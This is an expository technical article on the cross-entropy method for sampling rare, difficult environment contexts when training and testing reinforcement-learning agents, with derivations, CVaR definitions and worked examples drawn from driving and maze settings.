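# The cross-entropy method for sampling difficult training and test environments

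## Adjustable environments and the problem of rare bad conditions

The cross-entropy method is a technique for simulating rare events and for optimization. It draws a batch of samples from a probability distribution, selects those with the most extreme scores, refits the distribution to them, and repeats. Machine learning researchers have used it to choose environments for training and testing agents. Each sample is a setting of the environment, such as the weather or the behaviour of another driver, and the score is how well the agent does under that setting. After some rounds, the distribution favours the settings in which the agent does worst. A second distribution, called the reference distribution, describes how often each setting occurs in ordinary operation, and the search takes those frequencies into account.

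Such a technique is needed because the conditions that matter most are rare. A car that drives well on average may still crash on an icy road at night, and a simulator that faithfully reproduces ordinary traffic will seldom generate those conditions. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that assesses the safety of industrial systems, describes how ordinary testing can use most of its budget on uneventful scenarios and leave testers knowing little about how likely failure is.

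### Agents, episodes and contexts

An agent, in this field, is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state (for a car, perhaps its speed and its distance from the car ahead), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state; a neural network often computes it. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return $R$ is the total reward of the episode:

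$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma \le 1$ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. A low return means a bad outcome.

The usual mathematical model of such an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model with a context, a variable that stays constant during an episode and affects how the environment behaves. Formally, a contextual Markov decision process is a function that assigns to every context $c$ an ordinary decision process

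$$\mathcal{M}(c)=\left(S,\,A,\,p^{c}(y\mid x,a),\,r^{c}(x),\,\pi_0^{c}\right)$$

in which the states $S$ and actions $A$ are the same for all contexts, while the transition probabilities $p^c$, the rewards $r^c$ and the starting distribution $\pi_0^c$ may differ. One of their examples is the blood sugar of diabetes patients, which depends on age and gender. A modeller could write the patient's age into the state instead. But age does not change during a measurement, so the enlarged model would fall apart into separate pieces with no transitions between them.

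Contexts have many names. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game that generates a random new level for each episode. In physical control, contexts are quantities such as friction and mass. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) reports that policies trained with deep networks tend to overfit to their training contexts.

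Driving simulators have especially many adjustable conditions. Engineers using the simulator that Waymo (2026) built for its driverless cars can set the time of day and the weather through written instructions, and can separately change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. Researchers in this field call one combination of hour, weather and traffic a context, and one simulated drive in that context an episode.

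Hallak and colleagues left open how the environment picks its context: at random, adversarially or in some other fashion. A sampler needs something more definite. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a reference distribution $D_{\phi_0}$ over contexts, where $\phi_0$ stands for the numbers that fix its shape. The probability of meeting context $C$ and then living through the sequence of events $\tau$ under policy $\pi$ becomes a product:

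$$P(C,\tau)=D_{\phi_0}(C)\,P_C^{\pi}(\tau)$$

The sampler can change only the first factor; the agent and the environment determine the second. The sampler replaces $D_{\phi_0}$ with a sampling distribution $D_\phi$ chosen from a parametric family (a set of distributions that differ only in the values of $\phi$).

Greenberg and colleagues use the hour of a drive as an example. A data-collection programme might by default spread its drives evenly over the 24 hours. A beta distribution scaled to the length of the day is uniform at $\phi_0=(1,1)$, and other values of $\phi$ can concentrate the drives around particular hours. If some hours turn out to be riskier, the programme can change $\phi$ to collect more drives in those hours. The agent need not be given the context. In their set-up only the sampler has access to it, and the sampler has to learn by trial which contexts are bad.

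### Measuring the worst outcomes

"Worst" needs a definition. The user first sets a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst outcomes that matter, for example 5%. The $\alpha$-quantile of the return is the threshold that marks off this fraction,

$$q_\alpha(R)=\inf\{x : F_R(x)\ge\alpha\}$$

where $F_R(x)$ is the probability that the return is $x$ or less. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return at or below that threshold:

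$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

Suppose a policy drives ten episodes and earns returns of −50, −10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. If each return has probability 0.1, the two measures are as follows.

| Risk level | Quantile | Returns averaged | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | all ten | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | the lowest five | 10 |
| 20% | −10 | −50 and −10 | −30 |
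| 10% | −50 | −50 | −50 |

At a risk level of 100%, the CVaR is the mean. As the level falls, the average covers fewer and worse episodes, until only the minimum remains. For this list, any level below 10% gives −50 again. The risk level thus sets the objective anywhere from average performance to the worst case. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason not to optimize the worst case alone. In some problems the worst case is unavoidable, as with a medical treatment that is sometimes fatal whatever the doctor does, and a policy trained only to raise the minimum then has nothing to improve.

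The quantile alone would be a poor objective because it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the −50 in the list were −500, the 20% quantile would stay at −10, but the CVaR would drop from −30 to −255. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, raised this objection to value at risk, the banks' standard measure, which is the quantile with its sign reversed. Their replacement is CVaR under another name, again with losses as positive numbers. For a finite sample, they calculate it as in the table, by sorting the outcomes and averaging the lowest share.

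They also dealt with a complication that the simple formula for CVaR leaves out. At a risk level of 25%, the worst part of the list of ten is two and a half returns. The quantile is 20, and averaging every return at or below it covers 30% of the probability and gives about −13. The more careful definition counts only half of the third return, so that the weights add up to 25%, and gives −20. The two definitions agree for continuous returns but can differ greatly when many episodes end with exactly the same score.

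Another choice is whether to rank episodes or tasks. Greenberg and colleagues ranked single episodes in 2022. In their 2023 work, on agents that must adapt to many tasks, they averaged the return within each task and then took the worst fraction of tasks. With averaging, one unlucky episode in an easy task has little effect, whereas it may land in the tail when episodes are ranked individually.

### What ordinary sampling costs

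In a driving experiment in the 2022 work, the risk level was 1% and each training step used a batch of 400 episodes. If the contexts are drawn directly from the reference distribution, about four of those episodes fall in the worst 1%. A standard training method for CVaR learns from the four episodes with the lowest returns and ignores the other 396. Over the experiment's 500 steps, it learns from 2,000 of the 200,000 episodes.

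Four is also only an average. By the binomial distribution, about one batch in eleven contains at most one episode from the true worst 1%, and nearly 2% contain none. The training method still takes the four episodes with the lowest returns in such a batch, but at least three of them are episodes that the user did not mean to single out. Bigger batches would help, but a batch would need about 10,000 episodes to include 100 from the tail.

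The same experiment shows how much changing the context distribution can increase the frequency of rare events. The agent follows a leading car that makes 20 random decisions per episode, and each decision is an emergency brake with probability 0.002. About 4% of episodes therefore contain an emergency brake, or 16 in a batch of 400. Raising the probability to 0.02 increases the share to about a third. Not every emergency brake leads to a bad outcome, and some bad outcomes have other causes, so a sampler has to use the returns to determine which settings to raise.

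How much the waste matters depends on how much time and computation an episode takes, and recent work suggests that this is a problem well beyond driving. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) identify evaluating tasks as a bottleneck both in robot control and in training language models on reasoning problems, where measuring the difficulty of one prompt means generating long chains of reasoning. Unlike the cross-entropy method, their approach uses a separate model to predict which tasks will be hard, and the agent attempts only the tasks that model selects.

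*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of rare bad conditions when evaluating a fixed policy. Complete runs of a language-model workflow seldom reach the step at which, for example, a tool returns a wrong value, so they use nearly all the budget on other parts of the workflow. The paper's method restarts the process from chosen intermediate states. On small benchmark problems, it needed two to four times fewer queries than complete runs to reach the same accuracy. Restarting this way requires control over the middle of an episode, whereas a context sampler needs control only over the starting conditions.

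### Importance weights and KL divergence

Oversampling bad contexts distorts every average that one computes from the sample. The correction is the importance weight, a context's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution:

$$w(C)=\frac{D_{\phi_0}(C)}{D_{\phi}(C)}$$

Suppose a car does a quarter of its driving at night and fails in 4% of night drives and 0.4% of day drives. Its true failure rate is $0.25\times 4\%+0.75\times 0.4\%=1.3\%$. A tester who runs half of the simulated drives at night will see failures in 2.2% of them. Weighting each night drive by $0.25/0.5=0.5$ and each day drive by $0.75/0.5=1.5$ recovers the true rate, since $0.5\times 0.5\times 4\%+0.5\times 1.5\times 0.4\%=1.3\%$.

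The cancellation works in general. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove it in a few lines for the probability of failure. With $\ell(c)$ equal to 1 if context $c$ leads to failure and 0 otherwise, and with a sum in place of their integral,

$$\sum_c D_\phi(c)\,\frac{D_{\phi_0}(c)}{D_\phi(c)}\,\ell(c)=\sum_c D_{\phi_0}(c)\,\ell(c)$$

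and the right-hand side is the failure rate under ordinary conditions. The sampling distribution must give some probability to every context that can occur and lead to failure, since no weight can restore a case that never appears. Nor does the result promise precision. It concerns the average over many repetitions, and a single estimate can be far off if a few contexts carry very large weights.

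A second tool measures how far apart two whole distributions are. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of $q$ from $p$ is the average, over draws from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is zero when the distributions agree. It is infinite when $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows.

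If $p$ is the reference distribution and $q$ the sampling distribution, the ratio inside the logarithm is the importance weight. For the night and day drives, the divergence is about 0.131 in that direction and 0.144 in the other, so it depends on the order of its arguments and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The cross-entropy method uses this divergence to choose the member of the parametric family closest to the distribution of contexts in the worst episodes.

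### Training a policy and testing a finished one

Samplers of this kind are used for both training and testing. In training, they improve the policy by having the agent practise on bad contexts more often than it would normally meet them. Importance weights in the update keep rare contexts from counting as though they were common. Wen and colleagues point out that one policy update can reverse which of two tasks is harder, so a list of hard contexts goes out of date as the agent learns.

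The hardest contexts are not always the most useful. For robust control, Wen and colleagues select tasks near the worst predicted outcome, but for language models they prefer prompts that the model solves about half the time.

Testing leaves the policy unchanged and aims to learn about it. An engineer who only wants to find and fix failures can search bad contexts without using importance weights, but estimating how often the system fails requires them. Ordinary sampling is especially weak for such estimates. If a system fails on average once in 10,000 episodes, 10,000 episodes have a 37% chance of including no failures. Dietrich and colleagues study a car that must brake behind another, and seek an upper bound on its failure probability at a stated confidence level. They find the dangerous starting conditions with a statistical model of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, whereas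 a cross-entropy sampler would refit a distribution.

Both uses assume that someone can choose the contexts. Greenberg and colleagues state this assumption in 2022 and 2023 and argue that it often holds, both in simulation and in physical data collection, where a company can decide which roads its cars drive to gather experience. Control may be partial, since the operator of a real fleet can pick the hour and the route but not whether a pedestrian steps into the road. A simulator removes that limit, but DNV notes that in testing, the resulting failure rate is accurate only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real system and the reference distribution resembles real operating conditions.

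## How the method fits a distribution to the worst cases

### Origin in rare-event simulation

The cross-entropy method comes from operations research, where engineers often need the probability of a rare failure. A telephone network, for example, might reject one call in a million under normal load. Estimating that probability with a relative error of 1% takes about ten billion ordinary simulation runs, according to a formula in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn.

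Reuven Rubinstein introduced the forerunner of the method in *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events* (1997). His algorithm simulated a system under altered parameters that made the rare event more frequent, and corrected for the change with importance weights. It searched for the parameters that gave the corrected estimate the smallest variance. In 1999 he minimized the KL divergence instead of the variance, which made the calculation much simpler. He also found that the new procedure could solve hard optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

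*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) explains both uses for a wide audience. Shie Mannor co-wrote both the tutorial and the 2022 work in which Greenberg and colleagues applied the method to contexts.

### The ideal sampling distribution

Suppose the aim is to estimate how often the return falls to a threshold $q$ or below, and suppose for the moment that the context alone determines the return. The contexts with $R(C)\le q$ form the bad region, and $\alpha$ is the probability of that region under the reference distribution. The best distribution to sample from is then the reference distribution restricted to the bad region:

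$$g^*(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{R(C)\le q\}\,D_{\phi_0}(C)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Inside the bad region, relative probabilities stay the same. If one dangerous kind of storm is twice as common as another in ordinary operation, it is also twice as common under $g^*$.

Every context drawn from $g^*$ is bad and has the same importance weight, $\alpha$. A single draw would therefore give $\alpha$ exactly, as de Boer and colleagues point out. However, writing down $g^*$ requires already knowing $\alpha$. A user who trains an agent chooses $\alpha$ in advance, but still does not know the threshold $q$ or where the bad region lies.

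In most environments chance also plays a part, and the same context sometimes ends well and sometimes badly. Greenberg and colleagues therefore define the ideal distribution over pairs of a context and the events that follow it:

$$g^*(C,\tau)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{R(\tau)\le q\}\,D_{\phi_0}(C)\,P_C^{\pi}(\tau)$$

Averaging over the events gives each context a share proportional to its reference probability times its chance of a bad outcome. In the earlier example of night and day drives, night failures make up 1 percentage point of the 1.3% failure rate, so the ideal share of night drives is $1/1.3$, or about 77%.

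### From KL divergence to a weighted fit

The sampler can draw only from its parametric family, and $g^*$ usually lies outside it. The method therefore looks for the member $D_{\phi'}$ with the smallest KL divergence from $g^*$. When the context determines the return, the divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g^*\,\|\,D_{\phi'})=\mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln g^*(C)]-\mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln D_{\phi'}(C)]$$

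The first term does not contain $\phi'$, so it does not affect the choice. The second term, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average of $\ln D_{\phi'}(C)$ over the ideal distribution. If chance affects the trajectory $\tau$, the factor $P_C^\pi(\tau)$ appears in both distributions and cancels, leaving the same problem.

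Inserting the definition of $g^*$ turns this into an average over the reference distribution:

$$\max_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi_0}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}\,\ln D_{\phi'}(C)\right]$$

The constant $1/\alpha$ has dropped out, so the unknown probability is no longer an obstacle. The contexts in a batch, however, come from the current sampling distribution $D_\phi$. The importance weights $w(C)$ correct for that, and with a batch of $N$ episodes the problem becomes

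$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\phi'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(C_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le q\}\,\ln D_{\phi'}(C_i)$$

This is a weighted form of maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Here the data are only the contexts of the bad episodes. A context with weight 0.5 counts as half an observation because the sampler draws it twice as often as it really occurs.

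With $g^*$ as its first argument, the divergence is infinite for any sampler that gives zero probability to part of the bad region, so the fitted sampler has to cover all of it. If the arguments were swapped, the divergence would be infinite for any sampler that puts some probability outside the bad region. Every Gaussian does this unless the bad region covers practically everything, so the divergence couldn't be used to choose between Gaussians.

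Rubinstein at first minimized the variance, which seems more direct than minimizing the KL divergence. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002) compare the two in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*. The KL problem often has an explicit solution, whereas the variance problem generally requires a numerical search and may have several local optima. *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample* (2022) notes that the variance problem has no analytical solution even for Gaussians and that solving it numerically can take an extremely large amount of computation. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein also argue that the two solutions tend to coincide as the event becomes rarer.

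### Closed-form updates

The explicit solutions exist for exponential families, a class that includes the Gaussian, exponential, Poisson and Bernoulli distributions. Their probabilities (or densities, for continuous contexts) have the form

$$D_\eta(C)=c(\eta)\,h(C)\,e^{\eta\cdot t(C)}$$

where $\eta$ is the parameter and $t(C)$ is a short list of numbers computed from the context. For a Gaussian, the list consists of $C$ and $C^2$. Setting the derivative of the weighted likelihood to zero gives a condition that Kroese and colleagues derive for the whole class:

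$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_{\text{new}}}[t(C)]=\sum_i\omega_i\,t(C_i),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{w(C_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le q\}}{\sum_j w(C_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{R_j\le q\}}$$

The new distribution must have the same averages of $t$ as the weighted bad contexts, so the update for common families takes a line or two of arithmetic.

| Family | Possible context | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | temperature | $\mu=\sum_i\omega_iC_i$ and $\sigma^2=\sum_i\omega_i(C_i-\mu)^2$ |
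| Exponential | length of a delay | mean $=\sum_i\omega_iC_i$ |
| Bernoulli | night (1) or day (0) | probability of 1 $=\sum_i\omega_iC_i$ |
| Categorical | one of several manoeuvres | probability of each value = sum of $\omega_i$ over the contexts with that value |

For example, if the distribution is exponential with mean $m$, the logarithm of its density at $C$ is $-\ln m-C/m$, and the derivative with respect to $m$ is $-1/m+C/m^2$. The weighted sum of these derivatives over the bad contexts is zero exactly when $m$ equals the weighted average of those contexts.

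In the Bernoulli case, if the sampler runs half of its drives at night, night failures make up 2% of all drives and day failures 0.2%. Multiplying these by the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 gives 1% and 0.3%, so the update sets the share of night drives to $1/1.3$, or 77%. One update reaches this ideal share because a Bernoulli distribution can represent any mixture of two contexts.

If a context has several independent components, the sampler updates each one separately, using the same weights. Greenberg and colleagues do this in a maze where a guard may demand payment. One component is whether the guard is present, which has a reference probability of 20%, and the other is the size of the payment, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 32. The sampler updates the probability and the mean, each with its own weighted average.

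For some families, the parameters have to be found with a numerical solver. One example is the beta distribution, which suits the hour of a drive and whose condition involves the averages of $\ln C$ and $\ln(1-C)$. In a test with a one-parameter beta family, Greenberg and colleagues matched the mean instead.

### Approaching the tail in stages

The fit fails if a batch contains no bad episodes, because every term in the sum is then zero. A handful of bad episodes is also too few. A Gaussian fitted to the worst 1% of a batch of 400, which is about four episodes, is mostly noise.

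The remedy is to begin with a less extreme threshold. The method takes the worst 20% of the batch, for example, and fits the distribution to those 80 episodes. The refitted distribution produces bad contexts more often, so the worst 20% of the next batch lie further out in the tail. This percentage is the selection fraction $\beta$. In each round the threshold is

$$q'=\max\left(q,\;\hat q_\beta\right)$$

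where $\hat q_\beta$ is the $\beta$-quantile of the returns in the current batch. Low returns are bad, so the larger of the two values is the easier target. Once more than a fraction $\beta$ of the batch falls below $q$, the formula selects $q$ itself and the threshold stops moving. At least $\beta N$ episodes enter every fit.

A small $\beta$ moves the distribution further in each round but leaves fewer episodes for the fit. Kroese and colleagues call values between 1% and 10% typical, while Greenberg and colleagues often use 20%. De Boer and colleagues say that the batch must grow with the number of parameters the fit estimates.

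With a fixed threshold $q$, the full loop is as follows.

1. Set $\phi=\phi_0$, so that the sampler starts from the reference distribution.
2. Draw contexts $C_1,\dots,C_N$ from $D_\phi$, run one episode in each and record the returns $R_1,\dots,R_N$.
3. Compute the weights $w_i=D_{\phi_0}(C_i)/D_\phi(C_i)$.
4. Find the $\beta$-quantile of the returns and set $q'=\max(q,\hat q_\beta)$.
5. Replace $\phi$ with the parameters that maximize $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le q'\}\ln D_{\phi'}(C_i)$.
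6. If $q'$ is still above $q$, return to step 2.

To estimate a probability, de Boer and colleagues leave the loop at this point and draw a fresh sample of $N_1$ contexts from the final distribution. The estimate is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}w(C_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le q\}$$

The last sample is usually much larger than the earlier ones. Kroese and colleagues suggest 1,000 draws per round and 100,000 at the end. A sampler for training episodes has no final stage. It keeps repeating the loop, supplies every batch to the agent, and has to adjust its threshold as the agent changes.

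De Boer and colleagues try the procedure on a small network with five links, whose random lengths follow exponential distributions. They estimate the probability that the shortest path from one end to the other is longer than 2, which is about 13 in a million. With 1,000 samples per round and a selection fraction of 10%, the threshold rises from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. The mean length of the first link grows from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third hardly changes, from 0.10 to 0.13. This difference comes from the weighted averages, without anyone specifying which links matter. A final sample of 100,000 gives an estimate with a relative error of 3% after three seconds of computing. Ordinary simulation needs 100 million samples and over 6,000 seconds for the same accuracy.

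The staged loop is less accurate with many variables. Kroese and colleagues consider 80 independent events, each with probability 0.1, and ask how likely it is that at least 48 of them occur. The true probability is about $8.1\times10^{-28}$. The staged loop used 50,000 draws to fit its distribution, and a typical estimate from that distribution was $3\times10^{-28}$. They recommend skipping the stages and drawing approximately from $g^*$ with a Markov chain, a random walk designed to visit points in the right proportions, then fitting the distribution to those draws without weights. With 10,000 draws for the fit, this gave $7.96\times10^{-28}$. However, it requires an explicit formula for the score, and the return of a simulated agent rarely has one.

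### A worked example

With only one variable, each round can be worked out by hand. In this example, the context $C$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the return is $-C$, so larger contexts are worse. The risk level is 1%, the selection fraction is 20%, and the batches are large enough to ignore sampling noise. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein analyse the more general case of the minimum of several exponential variables, and their formulas apply here.

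The probability that a context exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$. The worst 1% therefore begin at $\ln 100\approx4.605$. Beyond any threshold, the exponential distribution has the same shape as it had from zero, so contexts above $x$ average $x+1$. The importance weights make the refit compute this average under the reference distribution, whichever distribution supplied the batch. If the current mean is $m$, the worst 20% of the batch begin at $m\ln5\approx1.609m$, and the update is

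$$m_{\text{new}}=\min(4.605,\;1.609\,m)+1$$

In the first round the threshold is 1.609 and the mean rises to 2.61. In the second, the threshold is 4.20 and the mean rises to 5.20. In the third, the worst 20% would begin at 8.37, which is beyond the target of 4.605, so the method uses the target as the threshold. The mean rises to 5.61, and further rounds change neither value.

| Mean of the sampling distribution | Samples in the worst 1% | KL divergence from the ideal | Reduction in variance |
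|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 | none |
| 2.61 | 17% | 2.11 | 11.7-fold |
| 5.20 | 41% | 1.73 | 16.6-fold |
| 5.61 | 44% | 1.72 | 16.5-fold |

The last column compares the estimated tail probability with an estimate from the same number of ordinary samples. For a single sample, the variance divided by the square of the true probability is

$$\kappa^2(m)=\frac{m^2e^{4.605/m}}{2m-1}-1$$

which is 99 at $m=1$ and about 6 at $m=5.61$. With 400 contexts, the typical relative error falls from 50% to 12%.

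Fitting raises the share of samples in the tail from 1% to 44%. The KL divergence stays above zero because the ideal distribution starts at 4.605, whereas every exponential distribution in the family starts at zero and has its highest density there. Greenberg and colleagues use the same case to illustrate how a family can limit the sampler.

The final refit slightly increases the variance, because the method minimizes the divergence, not the variance. The lowest variance for this family occurs at a mean of 5.16. The difference is only about 0.4%, and the method can take an average instead of running a numerical search.

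Reaching much rarer events takes few extra rounds. For the worst 0.01% of contexts, which begin at 9.21, the loop needs four refits instead of three. But the loop can stall if the selection fraction is too large. At the final mean, only 44% of the samples lie in the target tail, so a loop that always keeps the worst 50% cannot reach it. With $\beta=50\%$, the threshold stalls at 2.26, roughly where the worst 10% of contexts begin. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein avoid this by lowering the selection fraction whenever the threshold stops advancing and, if that is not enough, enlarging the batch. They prove that this version finishes after a finite number of rounds with probability 1, provided that every distribution in the family gives the target event nonzero probability.

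The large fall in variance depends on the context determining the outcome. In the night and day drives, where chance also has a large effect, sampling 77% of drives at night raises the share of failures in the sample from 1.3% to 3.2%. But the estimated failure rate is no more precise than under ordinary sampling, because day failures become scarce and each carries a weight of 3.25, which cancels the benefit of the extra night failures. Sampling about 51% of drives at night would minimize the variance, but would reduce it by only 27%. A distribution that produces many failures for an agent to practise on may therefore be a poor choice for estimating the failure rate.

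### Searching for a single best point

The method can also be used for optimization, with nearly the same loop. De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden string of ten binary digits. A guess scores one point for each digit that matches, and the program receives only the score. The program starts by setting each digit to 1 with probability one half, draws 50 guesses, and keeps the best five or so, including any ties. The new probability for each position is the fraction of these guesses that have a 1 there. After three rounds, every probability is 0 or 1, and the distribution produces only the hidden string.

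The optimization version omits the importance weights. Rare-event estimation needs them because it estimates a probability under the reference distribution. The string puzzle starts from even odds only for convenience, so there is no need to correct for them. The optimization version also has no fixed threshold. Its target is the best attainable score, which is unknown, so the threshold keeps rising as long as the samples improve.

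The distribution then shrinks towards one point. Kroese, in *Cross-Entropy Method*, writes that with Gaussians the mean ideally approaches the best solution while the standard deviations go to zero, and a user can stop the search once they are small enough. If there are two equally good solutions, the search typically fluctuates between them before settling on one. It can also settle too early, because once the probability of a digit reaches 0 or 1 it usually stays there, even if that value is wrong. De Boer and colleagues therefore often move the parameters only 40% to 90% of the way to their new values.

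Researchers in reinforcement learning had already used this version to search for good policies. In one of the tutorial's experiments, the program searches for a route through a 20-by-20 maze. It samples 1,000 routes per round, makes the actions on the best 3% more likely in the next round, and finds the target within five to ten rounds. Greenberg and colleagues use cross-entropy only to choose the contexts, and train the policy with a separate gradient-based method.

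Collapsing onto a single point would be a fault for that task. An optimizer used to find bad weather would end up repeating the most destructive storm its simulator can produce, however improbable. The sampling version keeps the weights and stops at a fixed part of the tail, so its batches contain a range of bad weather, and the more likely kinds count for more in the fit.

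## How the reference distribution constrains the search

A search for an agent's worst conditions can drift towards conditions that almost never occur. The reference distribution limits this drift in four ways. It supplies the importance weights, defines the threshold at which the search stops moving towards worse conditions, provides some of the episodes in each batch, and determines which contexts the sampler must still be able to draw. Greenberg and colleagues combined all four in their 2022 algorithm, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk). "Soft risk" refers to a separate feature, a training schedule that starts with all returns and gradually narrows to the worst.

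### Weights and the stopping threshold

The exponential example shows the effects of the weights and the threshold. The context has mean 1 under the reference distribution, larger contexts are worse, and the worst 1% begin at 4.605. The table gives the mean of the sampling distribution after each refit, with a selection fraction of 20% and batches large enough that noise is negligible.

| Refits | Weights and stopping threshold | Threshold only | Weights only | Neither |
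|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 6.81 | 5.20 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 5.61 | 11.4 | 9.37 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 46.4 |

Without weights, each refit describes the tail of the current sampling distribution instead of the tail of the reference. If the current mean is $m$, the selected contexts average $m$ above the threshold, whereas under the reference they would average only 1 above it. The update becomes

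$$m_{\text{new}}=\min(4.605,\;1.609\,m)+m$$

and once the threshold has stopped at 4.605, the mean still grows by 4.605 in every round. At a mean of 16, half of the sampled contexts exceed 11.1, a level that ordinary operation reaches about once in 66,000 episodes.

With weights but no stopping threshold, each refit correctly describes part of the reference tail, but that part keeps shrinking, from the worst 20% to the worst 1.5% and then to about the worst 0.02%. Without weights or a stopping threshold, the mean grows by a factor of 2.61 each round.

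A training sampler has to estimate the threshold from the returns. CeSoR estimates it using only the episodes whose contexts come from the reference distribution. With a batch of 400 and a reference share of 20%, the estimated 1% quantile is the lowest of 80 returns. In 45% of batches, none of these 80 returns is in the true worst 1%, so the threshold is too lenient. An estimate that is too strict does less harm, because the method then uses the worst 20% of the batch instead.

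The alternative is a weighted quantile, found by sorting all the returns from lowest to highest and adding up their importance weights until they reach 1% of the total. Greenberg and colleagues use this method in RoML (robust meta-reinforcement learning), their 2023 algorithm for agents that adapt to many tasks. When the sampler in the exponential example has reached a mean of 5.61, the weighted share of a batch of 400 that lies beyond the true threshold typically misses the correct value of 1% by about a sixth of that value. The unweighted share among 80 reference episodes typically misses it by more than the value itself.

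### Reference episodes and a moving target

In the classical method, a sample's score is fixed, but during training an agent's return on the same sample can change, and the threshold changes with it. *The Cross Entropy Method* (2022), the PyPI page for Greenberg's implementation of this sampler, lists repeated re-estimation of the quantile as the package's addition to the standard method.

The dangerous contexts can change as well. An agent that has mastered icy roads may now do worst in fog, and a sampler that has almost stopped drawing fog cannot detect this. CeSoR therefore draws a fixed share of each batch from the reference distribution. If fog occurs in 2% of ordinary drives, the 80 reference episodes in a batch include 1.6 foggy drives on average, even when the sampler no longer produces any. The chance of drawing no foggy episodes is 20% for one batch and 0.03% for five in a row.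 The drawback is that most of those 80 episodes are uneventful.

Greenberg and colleagues add that if the policy changes more slowly than the sampler, the target is effectively fixed while the sampler approaches it. The 2023 work also tested the opposite extreme, a sampler that never updates. It tried 100 tasks at the start of training, stored the hardest 5% and drew only from those afterward. On a simulated running robot, it gave worse results than RoML in all four versions of the task and worse than ordinary sampling in three.

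The sampler can drift back to the reference distribution when the context stops affecting the outcome. This happened in the 2022 maze after the agent learned to take the long way round, where it never meets the guard. Greenberg and colleagues credit the reference episodes, but the weights produce the same effect without them, because the ideal sampling distribution is the reference distribution itself when every context has the same chance of a bad outcome. A similar experiment in the 2023 work, with a slippery bridge and varying rain, used no reference episodes, and the sampler still returned to its starting point once the agent avoided the bridge.

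### Common support and clipped weights

The support of a distribution is the set of contexts it can produce. If the sampling distribution covered only the estimated tail, and the estimate was slightly too strict, part of the true tail would never appear. Greenberg and colleagues therefore allow only families of distributions in which every member has the same support as the reference, so the sampling distribution cannot match the tail exactly.

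Equal support is not enough to keep the weights under control. Take a Gaussian reference with mean 0 and variance 1, let high values be bad, and set the risk level to 1%. The worst contexts begin at 2.33. They have a mean of 2.67 and a variance of about 0.097, and the method fits a Gaussian with those values. Both Gaussians can produce any number. But for a sampling distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared weight is

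$$\mathbb{E}_\phi[w^2]=\int\frac{D_{\phi_0}(C)^2}{D_\phi(C)}\,dC\;\propto\;\int\exp\!\left(-C^2+\frac{(C-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)dC$$

If $\sigma^2$ is below one half, the positive square outweighs the negative one, so the integrand grows without limit and the average is infinite. The first refit, to the worst 20%, already reduces the variance to 0.22.

At the centre of the fitted Gaussian the weight is about 0.009. At $C=0$, the most common context in ordinary operation, it is about $3\times10^{15}$, but that context is more than eight standard deviations from the centre, so the sampler almost never draws it. In theory the weights average 1, but in a typical batch of 400 they average a few hundredths, because the batch is missing the high-weight contexts that would raise the average.

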